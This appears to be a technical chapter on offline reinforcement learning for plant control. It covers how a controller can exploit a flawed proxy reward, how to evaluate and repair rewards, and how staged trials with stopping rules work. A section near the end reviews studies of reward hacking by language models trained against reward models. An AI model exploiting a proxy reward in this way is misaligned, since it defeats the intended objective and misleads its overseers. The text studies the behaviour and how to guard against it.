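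One shortcut is to reuse the critic from training. *From Observation to Intervention* (2026), a study of when to hold buses at stops, ranks its policies by the average critic value in the last training epoch. This is risky when the candidates differ in pessimism. With conservative Q-learning, the top estimate in the A and B example is 11.00 at α = 0 and lower at every positive α in the earlier table. Ranking by critic value would therefore select the controller trained without pessimism, which chooses B.

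### Why held-out data does not check the evaluator

Comparing critics by their prediction error on held-out rows fails here, although it is the usual method in ordinary machine learning. Van der Laan, Syrgkanis and Kallus (2026), in *Model Selection for Off-Policy Evaluation via Bellman Tournaments*, explain that the squared gap between a critic's estimate and its target includes the target's random variation, which depends on the critic.

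Suppose a batch earns 10 in its first step and either 110 or 90 in its second and last step, with equal probability. With γ = 0.9, the correct value at the start is 100. The correct critic misses by 9 on every first-step row, because its target is 109 or 91, and its average squared error over all rows is 40.5. A wrong critic that also values the start at 100 but values the two outcomes at 105 and 95 has an average squared error of 22.6, so it scores better on the held-out test.

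Van der Laan and colleagues propose a tournament instead. They multiply each critic's one-step errors by its differences from each other critic, average the products over held-out rows, and choose the critic whose largest average, after a penalty, is smallest. This should help an engineer find the critic that best predicts the logged reward, but it can't test whether that reward is right.

### Indicators kept out of training

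Both methods can also estimate quantities other than the proxy reward if the engineer replaces r with another logged indicator and repeats the calculation. If each use of B causes 3 units of recorded wear and A causes none, the half-and-half policy has an estimated average wear of 1.5 units per decision, compared with 0.29 in the log. The engineer can then see that the proxy gain of 0.4 comes with a fivefold rise in wear, and can investigate without knowing what a unit of wear costs.

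Valve travel is a good first measure because the engineer can calculate it from the logged settings. Rework records are closer to what the owners care about, but somebody has to match each rejected lot to the hours when the plant made it. Alarm counts jump when a supervisor changes the alarm limits. Overrides in the old log mostly show where operators distrusted the old controller, and there will be no overrides of the new one until it starts running.

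These indicators are useful only as long as they are not used in the reward or in tuning. An engineer who tries 50 controllers and keeps the one with the lowest estimated valve travel has probably picked one whose valve travel was underestimated, so it makes sense to leave at least one indicator unused until the final check. The evaluation can also use a different discount from training. At γ = 0.9 and half-hour steps, alarms a day ahead get almost no weight, and an undiscounted sum over a week would be more informative.

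Coverage limits all of these scores. Van der Laan and colleagues assume that the log covers every state and action the new policy would visit. Engineers can therefore use a log to score a policy that more often makes moves the operators already made in similar conditions, but not one that uses a coolant setting nobody tried or whose small changes add up to an unfamiliar condition. For those policies, the wear estimate is as much a guess as the reward estimate.

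### How well offline selection works

Swazinna, Udluft and colleagues (2022) warn in *Comparing Model-free and Model-based Algorithms for Offline Reinforcement Learning* that policies trained on narrow logs with ordinary methods can look good during training but perform badly on the real system. Qin, Zhang and colleagues (2022) tested in *NeoRL* whether offline evaluation would catch this. Their benchmark has 52 tasks, including simulated robots, energy storage in buildings, and an industrial simulation with delays and noise. Most logs came from controllers at roughly 25, 50 or 75% of expert performance, with little or no added randomness. A separate controller of similar quality produced the evaluation data.

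They trained seven learning methods with many settings and then used three ways to choose one policy per method and task. The table gives average ranks among ten entrants, where lower is better.

| How they chose the policy | Conservative Q-learning | Imitation of the log | Logged controller without noise |
|---|---|---|---|
| True return in the simulator | 2.19 | 5.04 | 4.88 |
| Fitted Q evaluation | 4.35 | 3.33 | 3.33 |
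| Weighted importance sampling | 4.60 | 3.77 | 3.69 |

Conservative Q-learning was clearly the best method when its settings were chosen using the simulator. With offline selection, it ranked behind plain imitation, although the gap was smaller than the 1.88 ranks Qin and colleagues required for significance. The logged controller rose in the ranking only because the learned policies chosen offline were worse.

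The earlier preprint, *NeoRL* (2021), looks more closely at nine logs of a walking robot, with hundreds of candidate policies for each. Rankings from fitted Q evaluation had an average correlation of −0.005 with the true rankings. On a scale from 0 for the worst candidate to 1 for the best, the top-ranked policy averaged 0.09, while a random pick would have averaged 0.43. Trying out the five top-ranked policies and keeping the best would have given only 0.33.

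*A Survey on Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2022) reports two somewhat more encouraging results. In one benchmark, fitted Q evaluation did best overall, though no method did really well. Another study found it sufficient for tuning algorithms that stay close to the log. Qin and colleagues suggest that evaluation works poorly when the candidates include many extremely poor policies, because it doesn't distinguish them from the others. An engineer could therefore remove controllers that make obviously strange proposals before ranking the rest.

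All these experiments used the correct reward, so the failures come from value estimation alone. In a plant, errors from a flawed reward formula would add to these failures.

### What a failure to improve implies

Gao, Tu and colleagues (2025) made the setting harder in *NeoRL-2*. Its seven simulated tasks include a 100-metre water pipeline with delayed effects, a tokamak with only 20 logged runs, and a pair of sprung masses under a standard industrial controller. Every log came from a policy without added randomness. The researchers considered offline evaluation too unreliable, so they chose each algorithm's settings by testing in the simulator, which makes their results a best case.

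On a scale where 0 is random behaviour and 100 is an expert, each of the nine algorithms beat the logged data by more than 5 points on at most three of the seven tasks. Conservative Q-learning gained 14 points on the sprung-mass task and 12 on the pipeline task, but it scored only 11 on a blood-glucose task where the logged data scored 74. Neither NeoRL benchmark tested implicit Q-learning.

One of the tasks resembles a plant log that omits a penalty. A running robot earns reward for speed but is penalized 100 points for exceeding a speed of 3.21. None of the 18 logged runs exceeded the limit, so the penalty never appears in the logged rewards. The logged data scored 73.6, conservative Q-learning 71.2 and imitation 70.2. Three of the four algorithms that train on simulated experience from a learned model scored below 25, and one of those scored −422. Such scores would be expected if the policies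 learned to run faster than the limit, but Gao and colleagues do not report violations separately, and the same algorithms failed on some tasks without a hidden penalty. Conservative Q-learning avoided most of this loss but did not improve on the logged data.

A cautious controller that merely matches the operators has not exploited the reward formula, because exploitation requires the proxy reward to rise. But this doesn't show that the formula is safe to maximise. The wrong-reward test can show whether such a controller responds to the formula at all. In a trial, the engineer has to read the proxy return together with the separate indicators.

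| Proxy return | Separate indicators | Most likely explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Higher | Same or better | A real improvement, as far as the indicators go |
| Higher | Worse | Reward exploitation, unless the gain is worth the harm |
| Same | Same | The controller resembles the old one, and the formula remains untested |
| Lower | Any | The critic was wrong, or the plant has changed since the log |

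### The reward for data-centre cooling

*Data Center Cooling System Optimization Using Offline Reinforcement Learning*, by Zhan, Zhu and colleagues (2025), describes one of the most thorough plant trials of offline learning. The plant was two server rooms in a large commercial data centre in China, where 10 or 11 air coolers per room blow air over pipes of chilled water. The controller sets each cooler's fan speed and water valve every five minutes. Its reward is

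r = r₀ − β₁Σf³ − β₂Σln(1 + exp(T_c − ρ_T)) − β₃Σo − β₄Σln(1 + exp(T_l − ρ_L)).

Here f is a cooler's fan speed, o is its valve opening, and T_l is the temperature of the air leaving it. T_c is the temperature measured by a sensor in a cold aisle, from which the servers draw their air. The ρ values are temperature limits, and r₀ is a constant that keeps the reward positive.

The formula cubes the fan speed because fan power rises with the cube of speed, so slowing a fan from 80% to 70% cuts its power by a third. The temperature penalties are soft. Before weighting, a sensor adds 0.007 to the penalty when it is 5 °C below its limit, 0.69 at the limit and 1.31 at 1 °C above it. A large enough energy saving could therefore outweigh a small violation, and the paper acknowledges that such penalties may not ensure safety in every condition.

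The paper sets each β to one divided by the average of its term in the log, so each term averages 1 regardless of prices. A 10% cut in average valve opening therefore raises the reward as much as a 10% cut in average cubed fan speed, although the paper describes the valve's effect on energy as marginal. The controller receives humidity as an input, but the reward includes neither humidity nor a penalty for changing settings.

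One room supplied about 180,000 rows of logs over 20 months and the other about 140,000 over 15 months. The logs covered a narrow range of actions because a standard industrial controller had moved the coolers in groups and its set-points had rarely changed. Zhan, Zhu and colleagues trained a model of the room's heat flows, with the known layout of coolers and sensors built in, and used its internal representation as the critic's input. Their policy maximises the critic's value minus the squared distance from the logged action, with a further penalty for actions that violate a physical symmetry in the model. The distance term makes the method pessimistic, and moderately relaxing it increased the energy savings.

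### The testbed comparison

The data centre's operator would not allow rival algorithms on live servers, so the researchers built a testbed with 22 servers and one cooler. They collected 61 days of data under more varied settings and lowered the cold-aisle limit from 25 to 22 °C. Each method ran for six hours at each of three server loads. The rivals were the cooler's standard controller, model predictive control, implicit and conservative Q-learning, a safety-focused offline method, and CCA, an older algorithm without pessimism.

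Conservative Q-learning and CCA saved energy but did poorly at keeping the cold aisle below its limit, while the new method had no violations. The paper also calls the new method the most efficient at every load. This seems to conflict with the lower energy use it reports for the other two, so the ranking on energy alone is unclear.

Surprisingly, conservative Q-learning behaved aggressively. A plausible reason is that it penalizes rare actions, and the varied testbed log contained more warm settings than an ordinary log would.

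Zhan, Zhu and colleagues also multiplied the cold-aisle weight β₂ by 5 and by 10. At low load, cooling energy was 29.7% of server energy with the original weight, 29.4% with 5 times the weight and 31.0% with 10 times. At high load, the corresponding figures were 26.9%, 27.5% and 26.1%. There were no violations. They conclude that the reward is robust. The same numbers would appear if the log and the distance term, rather than the reward, determined most of the behaviour. Retraining with zero rewards would distinguish the two explanations.

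### The production trial

Before the live trial, the team ran offline evaluations and inspected the controller's proposals without acting on them. The operator then let the controller run 4 coolers, later 6, and finally all of them. It ran for more than 2,000 hours during 2024 with no reported violation of the safety or operating limits.

The energy savings of 14 to 21% are reductions in the coolers' energy use per unit of server energy. In the first room, this ratio fell from about 4.4% to 3.6% when the new controller ran four of the coolers, and to 3.4% when it ran all of them. In the second room, it fell from 6.0% to 5.2% and 4.9%, respectively. The coolers had used about 25 kW in the first room and 37 kW in the second, so the savings come to several kilowatts per room. They do not include the electricity used to chill the water.

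The four-cooler results are stronger than the full-control results because they come from 7 to 9 May, just after the comparison days of 5 and 6 May. The full-control results come from late October and November, but their percentages are consistent with a comparison against the same days in May. Two other tests support them. The cooling ratio dropped when the new controller took over all coolers in the autumn, and it was lower at every server load during two 14-day periods in June and July.

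The trial measured some things that the reward leaves out. Hot-aisle temperatures clustered around 30 °C, whereas under the old controller they clustered near 29 and 31.5 °C. The new controller tended to slow the fans and open the water valves slightly, which could have shifted energy use to the chilled-water plant. The water pumps' speed and the temperature of the incoming water stayed about the same, which is reassuring, but measuring the chillers' electricity use directly would have been better.

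Wear is the main gap in the scoring. In a 48-hour comparison, several fans ran at nearly constant speed under the old controller, while the new one adjusted them throughout. The old controller also made drastic changes in a short burst, so it isn't clear which controller caused more total movement, and the paper doesn't report it. The software sent the coolers the average of the last five proposed actions, so any smoothness in the settings comes partly from this averaging and is weak evidence about the reward.

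Even counting valve failures would not have revealed extra wear within 2,000 hours. Suppose a valve normally lasts ten years and the new controller halves that. If all 11 valves in a room had run for 2,000 hours, the expected number of failures would have risen from 0.25 to 0.5. Most trials will end long before such a difference shows, so engineers have to measure the valve movement that causes the wear.

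### A trial procedure

Before the trial, the engineer should write down the separate indicators, their normal ranges under the old controller, and who has the authority to stop the trial. Choosing the indicators afterwards makes it too easy to pick ones that make the new controller look good.

The trial begins with shadow running, in which the new controller receives live readings and proposes actions while the old one keeps running the plant. A few weeks of this will expose late or missing readings and proposals outside the log's range. Operators can mark the proposals they would refuse, which gives an early indicator that doesn't depend on the reward formula. But the proposals never affect the plant, so shadow running can't reveal any gradual drift they would cause.

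The next stage is bounded authority, in which the new controller runs a few units within fixed limits on each setting and on how fast that setting can change. If the new controller reaches a limit, the old one takes over. The data centre's progression from 4 coolers to 6 to all of them is a good example to follow. Success with a few units is weaker evidence than it seems, because the units still under the old controller can compensate for the new controller's mistakes. The engineer should widen one limit at a time and repeat the checks after each change.

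Once the controller has its intended authority, it should alternate days with the old one, as BCOOLER did. Randomising the order within each pair of days prevents a weekly pattern from favouring either controller. Batch plants can alternate batches. Hours when operators override the new controller should still count towards its score, because excluding them would leave out hard conditions and make it look better than it is.

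A trial will usually detect a change in the proxy before it detects changes in the other indicators. Suppose the proxy is daily energy use, which varies with a standard deviation of 8%. Detecting a 5% saving with 80% probability, at the 5% significance level, takes about 40 days with each controller. If alarms occur at random twice a day, detecting a rise to 2.5 a day by the same standard takes about 140 days with each. A trial that stops as soon as the energy saving is convincing will be far too short to rule out a 25% increase in alarms.

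Alternating days also can't show how much slow damage, such as wear and fouling, each controller causes, because both use the same valves. To measure that, it is better to run the new controller on some units for the whole trial, keep the old one on similar units, and compare valve travel and inspection results.

The stopping rules should use indicators that are not part of the reward. The plant returns to the old controller immediately after a trip or a breached safety limit. For valve travel, overrides, alarms and rework, the engineer can set each threshold at the level that the old controller exceeded on one day in a hundred. Checking four indicators daily for 80 days would then produce about three false stops. Requiring two consecutive days above the threshold makes a false stop unlikely if the days are independent, but disturbances often last longer than a day.

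A good proxy score should never override a stop, although the plant manager will face the most pressure to continue when the savings are largest.

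## Correcting the reward and relaxing pessimism

If the proxy return rises in a trial while the separate indicators get worse, the engineer needs to correct the reward formula before the controller runs the plant again. This is easy when the engineer knows what the formula omits and the log records it. For valve travel, the engineer can subtract a penalty from each row's reward based on how far the valve moved, then retrain. Correcting the formula is harder when operators dislike what the controller does but nobody can say what is missing.

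### Adjusting rewards towards expert behaviour

Li, Hu and colleagues (2023), in *Mind the Gap*, infer the correction from records of an expert at work. Their method, Reward Gap Minimization, keeps the logged reward and adds a learned term:

corrected reward = proxy reward + Δr(s, a).

The method solves two nested problems. The inner problem is to find the policy that maximises the corrected reward minus α times the divergence between the policy's visits and the log's. The outer problem is to adjust Δr so that this policy's visits match the expert's as closely as possible. The method therefore treats a reward as correct if a pessimistic learner trained on it behaves like the expert.

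Normally this would mean running each candidate policy to see where it goes. The method avoids that by fitting a state value V to the logged rows. For each row it computes

(corrected reward + γV(s') − V(s)) / α,

and an increasing function of this number gives the ratio of the new policy's visits to the log's. A classifier that learns to tell expert rows from ordinary ones supplies the same ratio for the expert. The correction then moves in small steps to bring the first ratio closer to the second. The final policy imitates logged actions, weighted by the first ratio, and none of this requires access to the plant.

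Li, Hu and colleagues tested the method on 12 logs of simulated robots, with a single expert run to guide the correction. They trained on the true rewards, on rewards with half the signs reversed, and on rewards with all the signs reversed. The table gives average true scores, scaled so that 100 is expert performance.

| Method | True rewards | Half reversed | All reversed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Imitation of the log | 39.5 | 39.5 | 39.5 |
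| Implicit Q-learning | 59.8 | 32.0 | 14.0 |
| Conservative Q-learning | 60.5 | 35.5 | −0.3 |
| Reward Gap Minimization | 54.1 | 52.0 | 41.9 |

The correction lowered the score by about 6 points when the rewards were right and raised it by far more when they were wrong. If the reversed rows were a random half, the corrupted rewards average zero and carry no information about which action is better, so most of the gain in that column must come from the expert run. The scores of the two cautious methods also show that pessimism alone protects poorly against a badly wrong reward. These methods did better in the earlier wrong-reward tests, probably because those researchers used the true score to tune the pessimism for each reward.

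One expert run was enough because the robots' movements are deterministic. A plant would need more runs because feed quality and weather change from one shift to the next. The method also copies the experts' bad habits.

In the earlier two-setting example, the correction has the right sign, but its size depends on α, so it is not an estimate of the omitted cost. Setting B is truly worth 2 points less than A, but the formula scores it 1 point higher. Suppose two expert operators used B in 2% of their decisions, compared with 9.5% in the whole log. If the method measures divergence with the Kullback–Leibler formula, a standard choice, matching the experts puts B 1.6 points below A at α = 1 and 3.3 points below at α = 2.

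This matters if somebody later relaxes the pessimism. Suppose the experts had chosen B in 15% of decisions, somewhat more often than their colleagues. At α = 1, the corrected reward would still put B 0.5 points ahead, and the controller would choose it 15% of the time. Cutting α to 0.1 without refitting the correction would raise that to 95%. Li and colleagues note that the corrected rewards are fitted to one α and may not suit other methods.

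### Repairing the formula with comparisons

Operators who can't say what a cost is worth can often say which of two runs they prefer. Hatgis-Kessell, Bhamidipaty and Brunskill (2025), in *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking*, use such comparisons in a method called Preference-Based Reward Repair, or PBRR. It starts from the hand-written formula and a reference policy, which could be the old controller. Each round has four steps:

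1. Train a policy on the current reward.
2. Collect runs from this policy and from the reference policy.
3. Ask people which run in each pair they prefer.
4. Fit a correction g to all the comparisons so far, and add it to the original formula.

The comparisons alone do not settle what g should be. If an operator prefers a run that the formula ranked lower, g could raise the preferred run's reward or lower the other's. PBRR therefore minimises

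preference error + λ₁ × (average g² over pairs the formula ranked correctly) + λ₂ × (average g² over the preferred runs in pairs it ranked wrongly),

where g is summed over a run. The λ₁ term leaves the formula alone where it already agrees with people, and the λ₂ term favours lowering the reward of the disliked run. Both weights shrink over the rounds, so the comparisons eventually dominate.

In the two-setting example, operators choose A over B with probability 1/(1 + e⁻²), or 88% of the time, under the usual preference model. To reproduce this rate, the repaired reward must score A 2 points above B. Either raising A's reward by 3 or lowering B's by 3 would achieve this. PBRR tends to lower B's, which is correct in this case because the formula omitted a cost.

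Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues tested PBRR on four simulated tasks with known flaws in their rewards: pandemic lockdowns, insulin dosing, motorway traffic and a small gridworld. PBRR beat the reference policy in all four and, by the end, matched or beat every rival method, even when the reference policy was random. It usually needed fewer comparisons to do so. They prove that once the policy stops changing between rounds, it is at least as good as the reference policy, assuming a particular kind of noiseless preferences.

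The labels came from the true reward rather than from people. A plant operator comparing two shifts can't see valve wear, so the engineer should show valve travel and the other separate indicators next to each run. Optimizing a repaired reward harder is also risky. In the insulin task, results eventually got worse when training on the repaired reward ran longer than it had during the repair process.

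### Penalising departures from a trusted policy

A third approach keeps the formula but limits how far the controller can exploit it. Laidlaw and colleagues maximise the proxy return minus a multiple of √χ², where χ² measures how far the new policy's visits to states and actions depart from a trusted policy's. This objective follows from their bound on the true gain. To estimate χ², they train a classifier to distinguish the two policies' visits. Its output gives the ratio of the new policy's visits to the trusted policy's for each state and action, and the algorithm subtracts a penalty proportional to that ratio from the reward. The algorithm alternates between updating the classifier and improving the policy on fresh runs.

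The table gives median true returns over five training runs, all with χ² penalties. Higher is better, and the units differ between tasks.

| Task | Trusted policy | No penalty | Penalty on actions | Penalty on visits | Trained on true reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic (thousands) | −2.28 | −57.38 | −1.29 | −1.15 | −0.93 |
| Pandemic | −12.26 | −29.57 | −12.29 | −11.17 | −2.65 |
| Insulin (thousands) | −72.6 | −599.0 | −74.8 | −47.6 | −43.4 |
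| Gridworld | 5.86 | 2.35 | 6.24 | 9.17 | 8.54 |

The penalty on visits prevented exploitation in every task, but the amount of improvement it allowed varied widely. Training with it achieved 86% of the improvement from training on the true reward in the insulin task, but only 11% in the pandemic task. These are best cases, because Laidlaw and colleagues chose each penalty's strength using the true return.

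Liu and colleagues go further and train against the worst reward that could still have a given correlation ρ with the proxy. Let G be the gain in proxy reward over the trusted policy, in standard deviations. The guaranteed gain in true reward is then

ρG − √[(1 − ρ²)(χ² − G²)].

This bound is positive in exactly the same cases as the one from Laidlaw and colleagues, so both guarantee improvement for the same policies. The size of the guaranteed gain differs, which can change the policy the learner chooses. With ρ = 0.8, χ² = 1 and G = 1, the older bound guarantees a gain of 0.5 and the newer one 0.8.

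In simulation, the worst-case method achieved better worst-case returns than the original and stayed competitive on true reward. The original did worse partly because its classifier was undertrained, which let the policy visit states that the trusted policy never visited. More training reduced this, but Liu and colleagues still consider rare and unseen states an open problem. They also know of no principled way to choose ρ, and chose values from 0.3 to 0.9.

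The linear version may be more useful to an engineer. It assumes that the true reward is a weighted sum of known features with unknown weights, and finds the weights that would make the controller look worst. If the features include energy, temperature error and valve travel, and the worst case puts most of the weight on valve travel, the engineer knows which term to check first. The method's advantage shrank when the true reward depended on features missing from the list, so it can't identify a feature that nobody thought to list.

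### What a plant with only logs can use

| Method | What it needs | Usable with only logs and a few expert operators? |
|---|---|---|
| Reward Gap Minimization | A log, and some expert runs | Yes |
| PBRR | Fresh runs of each new policy, and comparisons | Only in part |
| Penalty on visits | A trusted policy, an estimate of ρ, and fresh runs | Not as published |
| Worst-case version | The same, plus a feature list for the linear version | Not as published |

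Reward Gap Minimization is the only one of these methods that such a plant could apply as it stands. The engineer would first have to identify the shifts that the expert operators ran and choose the ones that other operators agree went well.

Operators could also compare pairs of logged runs, and the engineer could fit PBRR's correction to their answers. This would expose the problem with B, which is in the log, but not problems with behaviour that only a new controller would produce. The engineer could use the full method once a trial provides runs from the new controller.

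The inner problem of Reward Gap Minimization penalises departures from the log's visits and needs no new runs, so a plant can use it to get something close to the penalty on visits. But the log then serves as the trusted policy, so this is another form of pessimism and does not correct the reward formula.

### How relaxing pessimism brings an exploit back

A cautious controller is usually meant to become less cautious. Swazinna, Udluft and Runkler (2022), in *User-Interactive Offline Reinforcement Learning*, built this into a controller called LION, which operators can adjust while it runs. During training, the policy receives a number λ between 0 and 1 as an extra input and learns to maximise

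λ × predicted reward − (1 − λ) × (distance from the operators' usual action)².

At λ = 0 the policy imitates the operators, and at λ = 1 it is free to maximise the reward. Swazinna and colleagues advise starting at 0, raising λ in small steps, and returning to the last good value if performance stops improving or the user becomes uncomfortable with the policy's behaviour.

This procedure is sensible, but much depends on what "performance" means. In the earlier coolant example, each extra kelvin adds 0.5 to the proxy reward and subtracts 0.25 from the true reward. If the distance penalty is 0.05 per squared kelvin, the controller raises the coolant by 5λ/(1 − λ) kelvin.

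| λ | Coolant change | Proxy reward | True reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 K | 0 | 0 |
| 0.2 | 1.25 K | +0.6 | −0.3 |
| 0.5 | 5 K | +2.5 | −1.25 |
| 0.8 | 20 K | +10 | −5 |

The proxy reward keeps rising as λ increases, so a user who watches only that reward sees no reason to lower λ. Equal steps in λ also change the coolant setting by very unequal amounts. Raising λ from 0.5 to 0.8 shifts the setting four times as far as raising it from 0.2 to 0.5, and the setting leaves the logged range of 4 K at λ = 0.44.

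*Automatic Trade-off Adaptation in Offline RL* (Swazinna, Udluft and Runkler, 2023) adds an autopilot that chooses λ without the user. This is convenient when the reward is right, but it also removes a check on a wrong reward, because the user who might have objected to the hotter coolant no longer chooses λ.

A higher return after a controller is given more freedom doesn't settle the question either. Durkin and colleagues found that their action correction raised implicit Q-learning's reward on a grade change in the simulated reactor. But that reward doesn't account for coolant moves, so the gain doesn't show whether the improvement required more valve movement.

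### Retraining on the controller's own data

An exploit can also return even if nobody changes a setting. *Challenges of Real-World Reinforcement Learning* (2019) describes the usual cycle, in which the first controller learns from the old system's log, the second learns from the first controller's log, and so on. Pessimism penalizes actions according to their distance from the log. If a controller uses an overrated action a little more than the operators did, the next log contains more of it, and the next controller receives a smaller penalty for using it.

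The table shows how fast this can happen in the two-setting example. It gives B's share of decisions when the plant retrains on equal batches of data, using the kind of conservative policy that mixes actions.

| Controller | Implicit, β = 1, newest data only | Implicit, β = 1, all data kept | Conservative, α = 0.5, newest data only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Operators | 9.5% | 9.5% | 9.5% |
| First | 22% | 22% | 18% |
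| Second | 44% | 34% | 33% |
| Third | 68% | 43% | 55% |
| Fourth | 85% | 50% | 80% |

Three rounds of implicit Q-learning at β = 1 have the same effect as one round at β = 3. By the fourth round on the newest data, the true reward has fallen from the operators' 9.81 to 8.30, while every proxy score has improved. Keeping the old data slows the drift but does not stop it.

At α = 0.5, a conservative controller that always takes its top-rated action adds no records of B to the log, so it does not drift. But if operators or deliberate exploration make B common enough in the log, the next version always chooses B. This sudden switch could be more dangerous than gradual drift because earlier rounds give no warning.

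In *Iterative Batch Reinforcement Learning via Safe Diversified Model-based Policy Search*, Najib, Depeweg and Swazinna (2024) deliberately retrained in this way, using a simulator built to imitate industrial control problems. In one experiment, the safety rule fits a bell curve to the logged actions in each state and penalises an action only if the curve's height there, relative to its peak, is below a threshold. With a threshold of 0.5, the controller can move about 1.2 standard deviations from the average action without penalty. If the logged coolant settings have a standard deviation of 1 K, the controller can move 1.2 K. If the standard deviation doubles in the next log, the same threshold allows 2.4 K.

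Najib and colleagues expect this loosening and write that the rule's impact will "naturally decrease over the batch iterations". The loosening did no harm in their simulator, where the average cost fell from 234.0 in the original data to 198.7, 197.0 and 194.0 over three rounds in which they also encouraged the policies to differ from one another. But they measured cost with the simulator's own reward, which was also the training objective, so the experiment could not reveal a cost that the reward omitted.

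New data helps the critic because it stops the learner from exploiting the same value errors more and more, as *Offline RL Without Off-Policy Evaluation* (2021) explains. But it doesn't correct the reward error, and it makes B look better supported.

*Choices, Risks, and Reward Reports* (2022) argues that an offline policy is less prone to reward hacking because it cannot explore and collect its own data. This is reasonable for a controller trained once, but a controller that is repeatedly retrained does collect its own data, only more slowly.

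One defence is to keep measuring pessimism against the operators' original log, even when the critic trains on all the data. In the example, this would hold implicit Q-learning's share of B at 22% in every round. But it also keeps the controller close to the old behaviour where the new data shows a real improvement.

### Pessimism's Paradox

Sahoo, Chadha and colleagues (2026) report in *Pessimism's Paradox* that more conservative offline training made a language model's later reward exploitation worse. They trained a 14-billion-parameter model offline on human preferences at three strengths of conservatism, which set how closely it had to stay to its starting point. Each version then continued learning online, with the average score of three smaller reward models as the proxy reward and accuracy on school mathematics problems as the true reward. They divided both rewards by their starting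 values and added up the amount by which the proxy exceeded the true reward. This cumulative gap was 31.1 at the lowest strength, 43.0 at the middle one and 145.8 at the highest.

Their explanation is that conservative training reduces the variety of the model's outputs, which leaves the online learner with little to do except exploit the reward models' mistakes. The measurements do not support this well. The entropy of the outputs, a measure of their variety, was nearly the same at all three strengths of conservatism (0.81 to 0.82), and the most conservative version gained a little entropy online. Its outputs were also closer to the reward models' training data than those of the other two versions. The appendix proves that entropy rises with conservatism, the opposite of the proposition it is meant to support.

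The perfect rank correlation that Sahoo and colleagues report is also weak evidence for their main result, because three numbers fall into increasing order by chance one time in six. The penalty's strength during online learning depended on the offline setting, so the versions differed in more than their offline training. The sum ignores every step at which the gap was negative, although the gap was negative most of the time and reached about −3 million for the least conservative version. A gap that large suggests that the calculation divided by a starting value close to zero.

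*From Curiosity to Caution* (2026), by contrast, supports pessimism. It has a language model generate many answers and picks the one with the highest reward score after subtracting a penalty for being unlike the model's typical answers. The penalty reduced reward hacking, which otherwise grows with the number of answers to choose from. Both studies differ greatly from plant control, where a controller adjusts a few dozen settings and the same formula is usually used offline and online. *Pessimism's Paradox* gives reason to doubt that a cautious first controller makes later learning safe, but not a good reason to start with a less cautious one.

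### Re-testing before each widening

The reward should be re-tested before each change that widens the controller's range. Looser limits on the settings and weaker pessimism both widen it. So does retraining on data from the controller's own operation, even if every setting stays the same.

The engineer can start by listing the actions that the controller uses more than its predecessor did, then compare the separate indicators for those actions and for the alternatives under similar conditions. Operators should also score a random sample of decisions without seeing the proxy reward. An exploit becomes easier to detect as the controller uses it more. A sample of 200 decisions from the operators' log would include about 19 uses of B, and a sample taken after the first controller has run would include about 45.

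The next step is to run the wrong-reward test on the new log, where the formula may have more influence than it did on the old one. If the controller now depends on the formula, the operators' scores matter more in deciding whether to continue.

If the re-test finds a flaw in the reward, the engineer should correct the formula, recompute the rewards on every logged row, old and new, and retrain before relaxing the pessimism any further. Tightening the pessimism is a reasonable emergency measure, but it doesn't fix the flaw, so the problem will return when the pessimism is next relaxed. The engineer should also keep the previous controller ready to run.
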